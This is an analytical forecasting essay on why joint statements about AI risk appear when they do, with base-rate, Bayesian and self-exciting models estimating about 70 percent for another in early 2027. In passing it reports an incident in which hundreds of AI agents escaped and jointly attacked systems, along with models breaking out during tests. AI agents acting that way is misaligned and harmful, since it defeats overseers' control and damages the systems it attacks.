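Eighteen of the 24 statements in the table came out around a meeting or deadline. In six of these cases, the organisers or their partners had arranged the meeting; these include the two early FLI conferences and the New Orleans gathering. In the other twelve, somebody else set the date, such as a government, a conference committee or a company selling shares. For a few of them, including the AI treaty letter, the evidence of a link between the statement and the event is little more than the dates.

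The July 2026 letter may also have been timed to a deadline. The AI Daily Brief notes that an executive order in June set a date of 1 August for a federal framework on AI safety testing. The letter came out four days before that date, and its signatories presented their request as building on government work to monitor new models. The deadline would explain the letter's timing better than the breach does, but no organiser has publicly given it as the reason.

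Dates can also match by accident. On the day the pause letter became public, the British government released a paper promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" on AI (GBH, 2023). FLI had started recruiting before then, and the letter leaked before its planned release, so it was not a reply to the paper, though it could easily have been mistaken for one.

Leaks generally make a statement's release date less informative about what prompted it. Rumours of a petition among AI company employees began on the morning of 28 July 2026, and *Pacing the Frontier* was out by the afternoon. The Next Web credits Bloomberg with first reporting that the petition was circulating. If the rumours hurried the organisers, the exact day is even weaker evidence of why they wrote the letter.

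### How competition works both ways

Competition gives people inside AI companies a reason to ask for outside help. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan, who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that developers feared a "winner-take-all competition". He thought a pause was unlikely, partly because companies did not trust one another to stop. McCoy called *Pacing the Frontier* the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", because the signatories wanted the government to do something the companies could not do alone.

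Competition also discourages executives from signing anything that might bind only their own company. The pause letter covered every laboratory, but a chief executive who signed it would have had to keep the promise whether or not rivals did. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not stopped development because they were in a "race to the bottom". The July 2026 letter did not bind its signatories, so Amodei could sign it.

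California's SB 1047 doesn't fit this explanation so well. OpenAI opposed the bill even though it would have applied to every large developer, which gave OpenAI little reason to fear being left behind by American rivals. How much a request would burden a company must therefore matter, as well as whether its rivals share the burden, so the table records boldness separately.

In 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and promised to put off their own. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique. The field was small, and little money yet depended on the experiments. AI companies have far more to lose. In July 2026, Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to hopes about AI at roughly 40 percent.

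The biologists also took their time. Participants at a conference raised the alarm in June 1973 and asked the National Academy of Sciences by letter to look into it. Berg's letter came out 13 months later, in July 1974, and the larger conference at Asilomar followed in February 1975. The discovery prompted this work, but no single dramatic event explains why Berg's letter came out in the month it did.

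Competition has been intense every month since early 2023, so it can explain the date of an AI statement only when it suddenly gets worse or takes a new form. This happened when Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, and again when the US defence department tried to play Google and OpenAI off against Anthropic in February 2026. "We Will Not Be Divided" responded directly to that tactic, so competition probably helped to start the statement as well as attract signatures.

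Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint in 2024 was about the AI race in general. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* names him as an organiser of Right to Warn and quotes him accusing OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence. He had probably believed this for some time, so the dispute over exit contracts better explains why he and the other signatories went public that June.

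Blaming competition helps to recruit AI company employees, but it can put off the voters and politicians they want to persuade. The AI Daily Brief warned that many people would hear "competitive pressure" as an excuse for continuing to make money.

### Events that produced no statement

If major releases or accidents regularly caused joint statements, statements should follow most of them. The next table lists nine well-known events and the first statement in the narrow count after each one.

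| Event | Next statement | Wait | Was there a link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats a Go champion, March 2016 | Asilomar AI Principles | 10 months | None known |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Letter to Amazon | Weeks | No, it was about facial recognition |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Pause letter | 34 months | No |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Pause letter | 15 days | Yes, for signatures |
| OpenAI announces o3, December 2024 | IDAIS, Shanghai | 7 months | None known |
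| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | 6 months | None known |
| Anthropic reveals Claude Mythos, April 2026 | IDAIS, London | Weeks | Perhaps, since it was about hacking |
| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | 7 days | Yes, for signatures |
| METR's report on the breach, August 2026 | Containment letter | 48 days | Probably |

The release of R1 is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the theory. R1, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, came close to the best American models at a much lower reported cost. A week after its release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. The news was about both capabilities and competition, and the release came three weeks before the Paris summit. Three of the supposed causes were present, yet no statement in the narrow count appeared for six months.

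The August 2026 report is a different kind of test because it made a known incident look much worse. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that before she helped investigate the breach, she had assumed only a few agents had escaped, when in fact hundreds had attacked together. Platformer describes alarmed messages spreading within hours of the 91-page report's release. Employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, when they knew much less, but they published no comparable letter in August.

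One possible reason is that the July letter was still open for signatures. Employees alarmed by the new findings could sign it, and those who already had would have gained little from signing another. An earlier statement can prompt replies, as when the British Computer Society responded to the extinction statement, but it can also make a second warning seem unnecessary.

People also expressed their alarm in other ways. OpenAI and many other companies issued their call on cyberdefence the day after the report. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and urged researchers at other companies to consider following him. Three days after that article, Amodei published his essay on slowing down, and other developers backed it separately, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. A prediction of an outcry in those weeks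 would have been right, but a joint statement did not come until October.

### Statements without a trigger

The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, the Pro-Human declaration and the IDAIS statement from Beijing had no obvious trigger. FLI or IDAIS organised each of them. An organisation with staff, contacts and a budget can arrange a poll or a meeting in advance and publish when the text is ready.

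Three such organisers, FLI, IDAIS and CAIS, organised or helped to organise 14 of the 24 statements in the narrow count. Some of what looks like the AI community's reaction to events therefore reflects these organisations' publishing schedules.

But capacity alone does not produce statements either. FLI was much better known after the pause letter, yet 31 months passed before its next statement in the counts. It published letters with Encode Justice and The Elders in between, so it could still organize them. Tegmark's view in September 2023 that politicians now had to act may explain part of the gap.

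In February 2026, Alex Turner tried and failed to get a statement from leading scientists. The association he approached was not ready to act. That same week, employees of Google and OpenAI, organised by outsiders, published a letter about the same dispute. This suggests that a trigger is much more likely to produce a statement if somebody is ready to run the campaign.

### The error of starting from the statements

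People usually explain a joint statement by looking backwards from it for a cause, and they almost always find a candidate. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that, at the current pace, significantly riskier new models would arrive "every couple of weeks". If he is right, every statement will come out within about a fortnight of a major release, even if organisers ignore releases entirely.

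The share of events followed by a statement has to be compared with the share expected by chance. The narrow count has 18 statements in the roughly 45 months since March 2023, or 0.4 a month. If they appeared at random, the chance of at least one in any given month would be 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about 33 percent. So about a third of all events, including irrelevant ones, would be followed by a statement within a month.

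The table above includes six events from 2023 or later. Statements followed two of them, GPT-4 and the Hugging Face disclosure, within a month. That is the number expected by chance, so the dates alone provide no evidence that big AI news makes a statement more likely. But six hand-picked events cannot rule out a real effect, and the signatories' own words support one in both cases.

Interviews with signatories, such as Struckman and Kupiec's, have a similar weakness. Suppose 80 percent of signatories cite GPT-4 as a reason for signing. If 80 percent of the researchers who refused were equally worried about GPT-4, that worry would do little to explain who signed. To find out what moved people, interviewers would also have to ask those who received the text and declined, but organisers rarely publish their names.

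Hindsight makes the problem worse. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1991 that the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone because people had hidden their opinions, and looked inevitable afterwards because people then felt free to voice them. In July 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees likewise revealed a worry that many had kept private. Their comments make the letter seem inevitable, but an observer in June could not have read them.

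### Which cause fits which statement

Statements by scientists to governments are the most closely tied to scheduled meetings. Organisers timed the weapons letters, the first IDAIS statement and the two UN statements to coincide with a meeting. The meetings determined the week each statement came out, but probably did not create the concern behind it.

Broad public campaigns happen mainly because an organiser decides to run one. FLI and CAIS choose the subject, how bold the request is, and usually the date. FLI took competition as the subject of its 2023 pause letter, and GPT-4 made it easier to recruit signatories. The pause letter then made it safer for others to sign the extinction statement. A model release can strengthen such a campaign, but there is no good example of a release starting one.

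Employee letters depend more on conflict. Three of the four counted grew out of a dispute about contracts, a bill or military use, and two of those also had a deadline. *Pacing the Frontier* is the exception, because the employees' companies mostly agreed with them. Competition best explains what the employees asked for, and the breach helps explain how many signed.

Accidents have the weakest record of prompting joint statements, and the containment letter is the only strong case. That could change, because incidents on the scale of the Hugging Face breach are new. Most of the record predates July 2026, so it is a poor guide to how scientists will respond if such breaches become common.

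Scheduled events are the easiest of these causes to see in advance. On 9 September 2026, Fortune pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI would have to describe the risks of their technology to investors before selling shares. Ten weeks later, CAIS released the MisAnthropic Statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading.

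## Estimating the chance of another statement

A joint statement meeting the narrow rule has about a 70 percent chance of appearing between 1 January and 31 March 2027, judging by the record up to early December 2026. The simplest method assumes that statements keep appearing at their average rate since 2023, and gives 68 percent. Allowing for clustering lowers that figure, and allowing for likely triggers raises it a little.

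### Writing the resolution criteria

The question needs a written rule before it needs a number. The answer is yes if a text meets all five of these conditions:

1. It becomes public, in any language, between 1 January and 31 March 2027. The date printed on it does not matter.
2. Its signatories warn of at least one risk from AI, or ask someone to reduce one. A text that only denies a risk does not count.
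3. At least five people sign it in their own names, and they do not all speak for one organisation.
4. At least one leading AI scientist or executive signs or formally endorses it within 24 hours of publication. The narrow count's definition of a leading scientist applies. A leading executive founded or helps to run OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division or xAI.
5. It is not a research paper, a court filing, a corporate pledge, a government document or a new version of an older statement.

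A judge chosen in advance should decide by 30 April, which leaves a month for obscure statements to surface.

The fourth condition allows 24 hours because Dario Amodei's name appeared on *Pacing the Frontier* some hours after the letter was published. Later forecasts will need an updated list of companies. In April 2023, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier companies. The companies it listed as possible additions included Yandex and Hugging Face, but not xAI.

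Several texts from autumn 2026 show why the conditions have to be this precise. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI down, and a few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* covers the two essays together as calls from both companies for limits on AI, so a careless judge could take them for a joint statement. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, described the September paper on an intelligence explosion as urging governments to act, as an open letter does. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers called recent incidents with AI agents "a warning shot to us all".

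| Text | Would it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, 30 November 2026 | No | One author |
| Altman and Brockman's essay, same day | No | Both speak for OpenAI |
| Intelligence explosion paper, 28 September 2026 | No | Research paper |
| State lawmakers' statement, 3 September 2026 | No | No leading scientist or executive |
| Court brief by Jeff Dean and others, 9 March 2026 | No | Court filing |
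| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 4 March 2026 | Yes | Yoshua Bengio endorsed it personally |
| MisAnthropic Statement, 18 November 2026 | Yes | Judea Pearl's signature is enough |

These criteria copy the rule used for the narrow count so that the past rate can be applied to the question. With stricter criteria, the past rate would be too high, and with looser criteria, it would be too low.

### The base rate

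The narrow count contains 18 statements from the 47 months between 1 January 2023 and the start of December 2026. That is an average of 0.383 a month, or 1.15 a quarter.

To turn the rate into a probability, imagine cutting the quarter into a very large number *m* of tiny intervals. Call the rate λ and the length of the forecast period *t*. Each interval has a chance of λ*t*/*m* of containing a statement, so the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − λ*t*/*m*)^*m*. As *m* grows, this approaches exp(−λ*t*), where exp(*x*) means the constant *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The chance of at least one statement is therefore

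P = 1 − exp(−λ*t*)

This is a Poisson model, which assumes that the rate is constant and that one statement does not affect the next. With λ = 18/47 per month and *t* = 3 months, the chance of at least one more statement is P = 1 − exp(−1.149), or 68 percent.

The window starts on 1 January 2023 because the rate rose that year, and an average over the whole period since 2015 would give only 40 percent. It should not start on 29 March, the date of the pause letter, because choosing a date on which a statement appeared guarantees at least one statement in the window, with no wait before it. Counting from that date gives 18 statements in 44 months, or 71 percent. Leaving out the pause letter reduces the count to 17 and brings the figure back to 69 percent.

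The distortion is small here only because there are so many statements. Someone who made the same mistake in June 2023 would have counted two statements in two months and expected one every month. Ending the window on the day of the latest statement causes the same problem.

Even 1 January is a date chosen with hindsight. A forecaster who thought that ChatGPT had changed the subject could start at its release a month earlier, which makes almost no difference. The choice of what to count has a far larger effect:

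| What counts | Statements since January 2023 | Chance in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow count plus research papers | 21 | 74% |
| Narrow count | 18 | 68% |
| Narrow count without IDAIS | 13 | 56% |
| Narrow count, clearly wide coverage only | 9 | 44% |

The last row is the relevant one for readers who take "another statement" to mean one like the pause letter or *Pacing the Frontier*. Half of the statements in the narrow count drew so little press coverage that most newspaper readers would never have heard of them.

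### Allowing for an uncertain rate

The true rate might not be 0.383 a month, because a process that averages 15 or 22 statements over the same period could easily have produced 18.

The standard remedy is to average the Poisson answer over all the rates that fit the record, giving more weight to those that fit it better. If the forecaster's initial beliefs about the rate follow a gamma distribution (a flexible curve over the positive numbers), the average has a simple form:

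P = 1 − ((*b* + *T*)/(*b* + *T* + *t*))^(*a* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of statements observed, *T* is the number of months observed, and *t* is again the length of the forecast period. The symbols *a* and *b* describe the forecaster's initial beliefs as if they came from an earlier record of *a* statements in *b* months. A forecaster with strong prior opinions would use large values for both, while one with hardly any prior opinions commonly uses *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 0.

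Readers can check the arithmetic with the broad count since 2023, which is ten statements in 47 months, excluding doubtful cases. The Poisson formula gives a 47 percent chance of another statement within three months, and the second formula gives 1 − (47/50)^10.5, or 48 percent.

With the real count of 18, the second formula gives 1 − (47/50)^18.5, which is again 68 percent. The two formulas agree because 18 statements are enough to estimate the rate fairly well for such a short forecast. With these settings, the gamma distribution gives a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between 0.26 and 0.56 statements a month. The chance of another statement in the quarter would be 54 percent at the lower rate and 81 percent at the higher one.

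Neither formula depends on how long it has been since the last statement, so each gives the same chance for January to March whether or not a statement comes out in December. But the forecast should fall as the quarter passes without a statement, because less time is left. If none has appeared by 1 March, the chance of one in March is about 32 percent.

Since 2023, no statement in the narrow count has come out in January or February, and the first-quarter statements of 2023, 2024 and 2026 all came out in March. If statements came at a constant rate, all eight Januaries and Februaries would be empty only about one time in 20. But with twelve months to choose from, some part of the year was likely to look quiet by chance, and FLI published both its first letter and its Asilomar principles in January. Adjusting the forecast for the time of year would therefore be rash.

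### Adjusting for clustering

One statement may make another more likely for a while. Journalists are interested, nervous people have seen others sign safely, and opponents want to reply. A self-exciting model, known as a Hawkes process after the statistician Alan Hawkes, describes this by letting the rate jump after each event and then fade:

λ(*s*) = μ + Σ α exp(−β(*s* − *s*ᵢ))

In this formula, λ(*s*) is the rate on date *s*, and μ is the background rate when there have been no recent statements. The sum Σ runs over all earlier statements, with dates *s*ᵢ. Each statement immediately raises the rate by α, and β sets how fast the increase fades. On average, each statement directly prompts α/β others. This ratio must be less than 1, or the statements would multiply without limit. The long-run average rate is μ/(1 − α/β).

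Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 1 per month, so that ten statements directly prompt three more between them and most of the effect is gone after two months. To match the observed average of 0.383 a month, μ must be 0.268. By 1 January, 24 percent of the jump from the MisAnthropic Statement and 7 percent of the jump from October's containment letter would be left.

The chance of a quarter without any statement is exp(−*A*), where *A* is the expected number of statements from the background rate and the remaining effects of earlier ones. If no statement comes out in December, the background contributes 3 × 0.268 = 0.80 and earlier statements contribute 0.09, so *A* is 0.89 and the chance of at least one statement is 59 percent. A statement on 31 December would raise that chance to 69 percent.

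Clustering lowers the forecast because, for the same total number of statements, it puts several into some quarters and leaves more of the others empty. The forecast rises above the constant-rate figure only when a statement is very recent.

The values of α and β are invented, and the record is too short to measure them. If α is 0.15 and β is 0.25 instead, each statement prompts twice as many others but over a much longer time, and the forecast is 64 percent. The variance of quarterly counts should be about 1.6 times their mean with the first pair of values and about 1.7 times with the second, so the two pairs would be very hard to tell apart from quarterly counts. The observed ratio since 2023 is 0.81, which is evidence against both pairs but does not rule out either.

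Exact dates would in principle help in fitting a Hawkes model, but several dates are approximate, and 18 statements give only 17 gaps from which to estimate the model's three parameters. The model also does not distinguish between one statement prompting the next and something else prompting both. The Bletchley Park summit prompted three statements that came out together in autumn 2023, but the model would treat the first as a cause of the other two.

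There is therefore little reason to trust 59 or 64 percent over 68 percent. The adjustment is mainly useful as a reminder that a busy autumn need not lead to a busy winter.

### If there is another incident

A forecaster can also split the question by whether a particular trigger occurs. Let *S* stand for a statement appearing in the quarter and *E* for a new incident like the Hugging Face breach. Then

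P(*S*) = P(*E*) × P(*S* given *E*) + (1 − P(*E*)) × P(*S* given no *E*)

The containment letter is the only statement clearly prompted by incidents. According to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями*, the Toronto professor David Lie said that worries about models breaking out during tests had directly prompted it. A forecaster who adds a separate effect for incidents would count this letter twice unless it is first removed from the base rate. The remaining 17 statements give a 66 percent chance of another statement without a new incident.

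The other two numbers are guesses. According to dpa-AFX, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported autonomous hacking incidents after OpenAI did, and scientists wrote one letter in response to all the incidents. This estimate therefore assumes that a new incident has a one in four chance of producing its own statement in time, which raises the chance of a statement from 66 to 75 percent if an incident happens. If the chance of an incident is 50 percent, the overall chance is 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 66, or about 70 percent.

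More alarming guesses about an incident raise the estimate less than one might expect, because a statement is already likely without one. If an incident were certain and had an even chance of producing a statement, the estimate would be 83 percent.

An incident may also come too late to affect this forecast. If a letter again took 12 weeks, as the containment letter did, one prompted by an incident disclosed after 6 January would not appear until April.

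In late November, several public figures raised alarms about AI separately. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Geoffrey Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's warnings. These statements suggest that an organiser would find willing signatories, but not that anyone is organising a joint statement. People who have just spoken out on their own may also feel less need to sign one.

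### The calendar for early 2027

Neither an international AI summit nor the opening of the UN General Assembly falls within the quarter. According to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from the Swiss communications office, the next summit opens on 21 June, nearly 12 weeks after the quarter ends. The General Assembly next opens in September. Organisers who want to time a statement to either meeting have a reason to wait.

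Other dates could still prompt something:

- **31 December 2026.** The Global Call for AI Red Lines' deadline for an international agreement expires. Its organisers have an obvious occasion for a follow-up, though repeating a demand that governments have ignored may not appeal to them.
- **3 January.** A new US Congress takes its seats. Amodei's essay proposed five principles for a federal law, including compulsory audits and a power to ban dangerous models, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A serious bill could attract letters for and against it, as SB 1047 did in California.
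- **January.** Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, until at least January, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on security. Critics could organise around a decision to resume, but they don't know its date.
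- **March or April.** The next IDAIS statement is due by about then, if the group keeps to its usual pace.

The last item matters most, because every IDAIS statement so far has met the narrow rule. It seems reasonable to give the next one a 35 percent chance of falling within the quarter. Based on the 13 other statements since 2023, there is a 56 percent chance that somebody else publishes one in that time. The chance that neither happens is 0.65 × 0.44, or about 28 percent, so the chance of at least one statement is about 72 percent.

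An IDAIS statement could therefore settle the question even if few newspapers report it. A forecaster who counts only widely covered statements should give the meeting much less weight.

### Early signs

Press reports that a draft is circulating would be the strongest sign that another statement is coming. But organisers try to prevent leaks, and a leaked text is often nearly ready to publish. Reports of *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a few hours before the letter did. An organiser's opinion poll on the same subject may give slightly more notice, since FLI published a poll two or three days before its call to prohibit superintelligence.

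Bayes' rule shows how much a press report of a draft statement should change the forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a report appears early in 30 percent of the quarters when a statement follows and in 5 percent of the quarters when none does. A report is then six times as likely in a quarter with a statement as in one without. The odds before the report are 68 to 32, or about 2.1 to 1. Multiplying them by six gives nearly 13 to 1, a probability of about 93 percent.

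A lack of reports is much weaker evidence. Under the same assumptions, it lowers the forecast only from 68 to 61 percent, because most statements appear without public warning.

The 5 percent allows for drafts that fail. A reporter who had heard about Alex Turner's unsuccessful attempt in February 2026 could have written an accurate story that led readers to expect a statement when none was coming.

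### Testing the methods on past quarters

The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score. For *N* forecasts it is

*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the probability given to each event and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

The table applies each method to the 12 quarters from January 2024 to December 2026. Each forecast uses only the statements published before its quarter began. For example, the forecast for the first quarter of 2024 is 71 percent, based on the five statements published in 2023.

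| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Constant rate since January 2015 | 0.37 |
| Always 50 percent | 0.25 |
| Self-exciting rate (α = 0.3, β = 1) | 0.24 |
| Constant rate since January 2023 | 0.21 |
| Uncertain rate since January 2023 | 0.21 |

A statement appeared in nine of the 12 quarters. The three quarters without one were consecutive, from October 2024 to June 2025, and account for most of the error in the last two rows. The self-exciting model did worst at the start of that gap. Three statements had come out in September 2024, so it gave a 78 percent chance of another by the end of the year, but none came.

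The good scores partly reflect hindsight. A careful forecaster in January 2024 would not have known that the higher rate of 2023 would last, and might well have used the longer record, which turned out to be the worst choice. The table of outcomes was also compiled afterwards, so a forecaster working at the time might have missed some of the less publicized statements.

Twelve quarters is also a very small sample. If the true chance of a statement were 50 percent each quarter, at least nine of the 12 quarters would still contain one about 7 percent of the time. Finer comparisons need far more data. Suppose the true chance is always 70 percent, and one forecaster says 70 percent every quarter while another says 60. It would take about 340 quarters, or 84 years, for the better forecaster's lead to reach two standard errors, when it would clearly be more than luck.

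The test supports using the rate since 2023 and gives no reason to prefer a more complicated model. The 70 percent estimate is the constant-rate figure, raised slightly to account for the IDAIS schedule and the chance of an incident. It is a rounded judgement, and 65 or 75 percent would be just as easy to defend.

### The record of public forecasts

In spring 2023, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates, predicted whether each of five executives (Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg) would have signed the pause letter by the end of May. All five questions resolved no on 31 May, according to Metaculus' *At the end of May 2023, will these individuals' signature be in* (2023).

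The 38 forecasters did well, with a Metaculus baseline score of 82.5. On that scale, a constant forecast of 50 percent scores zero and perfect foresight scores 100. A constant forecast of about an 11 percent chance that an executive would sign would score roughly the same as the forecasters.

But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the extinction statement one day before the questions resolved. The questions were about a single text, and the men objected to its one demand. Someone who took the Metaculus forecasts as a sign that the five men would not sign any warning would therefore have been wrong about three of them.

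A second Metaculus question, opened on 17 May 2023, was about whether at least three frontier AI companies would issue a joint statement "committing to constrain their AI's capabilities" before 2026. An undated copy of the page shows 17.2 percent from 53 forecasters. A mid-2025 copy of Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) shows 10 percent, and the figure had dropped to 0.5 percent by early November, when Metaculus listed 59 forecasters. Bettors on Manifold still gave the same event 2 percent in mid-December. The Metaculus question resolved no, according to Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*.

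The Seoul commitments of May 2024 evidently did not meet the question's criteria, perhaps because they were conditional and each company set its own limit on risk. But they sound like a joint promise to constrain capabilities to a casual reader, so the answer was less obvious than the final forecasts make it look.

A third question has a similar gap. *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked about a different promise, and of the three companies listed, only OpenAI set up such a committee by 2025. The same page links to a forecast, which stood at 15 percent in September 2025, that the chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet would publicly commit to specific limits on AI autonomy before 2027. Amodei has since announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones, according to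 Business Standard. Whether or not that counts as a limit on autonomy, it cannot settle the forecast, which does not cover Anthropic.

These questions are about named people or companies, not whether any qualifying statement will appear, so they don't directly test the forecast here. They do suggest that forecasters can judge well how executives will respond to a specific demand. They also show that a question's exact wording matters, because a forecast of "no" can be right even when something very similar happens.

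### Is there a sound reference class?

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster calculates a base rate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI have no usable reference class. Car insurers can look at thousands of similar drivers, but AI has never caused an extinction. There is also no reliable theory from which to deduce the probability, as there partly is for asteroid impacts. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which the paper calls "feelings dressed up as numbers".

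Their main evidence is that the judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction by 2100. An AI expert near the top of the range still gave a probability at least 100 times higher than a general forecaster near the bottom.

The objection is much weaker against forecasts of joint statements, because there are 18 recent cases, several from organisers who are still active, and the forecast can be checked within months. The two researchers accept that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". They also think forecasts of AI milestones can be worthwhile, since a forecaster can build a track record on them. Their complaint that scoring rules cannot detect exaggerated estimates of very rare events does not apply to a probability near 70 percent.

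Some of the problem remains because the forecaster still has to choose which class of statements to count. AISafety.info's overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* describes three letters from 2023 to October 2025 as the ones that received greater media attention. A forecaster who counted only those three over the 34 months would have put the chance of another in the next quarter at 23 percent. The narrow count for the same months has 13 statements and gives 68 percent. Both calculations are correct, but they estimate the chance of different events, and a headline about "another AI letter" would not show which.

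The reference class may also stop being a good guide to future statements. The rate could fall sharply if Bengio, who signed most of the 18 statements, becomes more selective, or rise if breaches like the one at Hugging Face become routine. The constant-rate formula doesn't account for either change. The objection applies in full to the guesses about incidents and the values of α and β, because they are based on hardly any data. That is why they change the final estimate by only a couple of percentage points.

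The researchers also worry about definitions. In their essay, they agree with a Metaculus forecast that gives a 96 percent chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defines this as passing certain exams. They think policymakers can learn very little from such a weak definition. The narrow rule has a similar weakness, because a statement by 19 scientists at a private meeting can satisfy it as fully as a letter that makes national news.

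They object to using such probabilities to justify costly public policy, but not to companies or private individuals using them. An error of ten percentage points matters little to a journalist planning coverage or an organiser wondering whether a rival letter is about to appear. A politician who cited the 70 percent as evidence of danger from AI would be misusing it, because the estimate depends heavily on the publishing habits of a few organisations.
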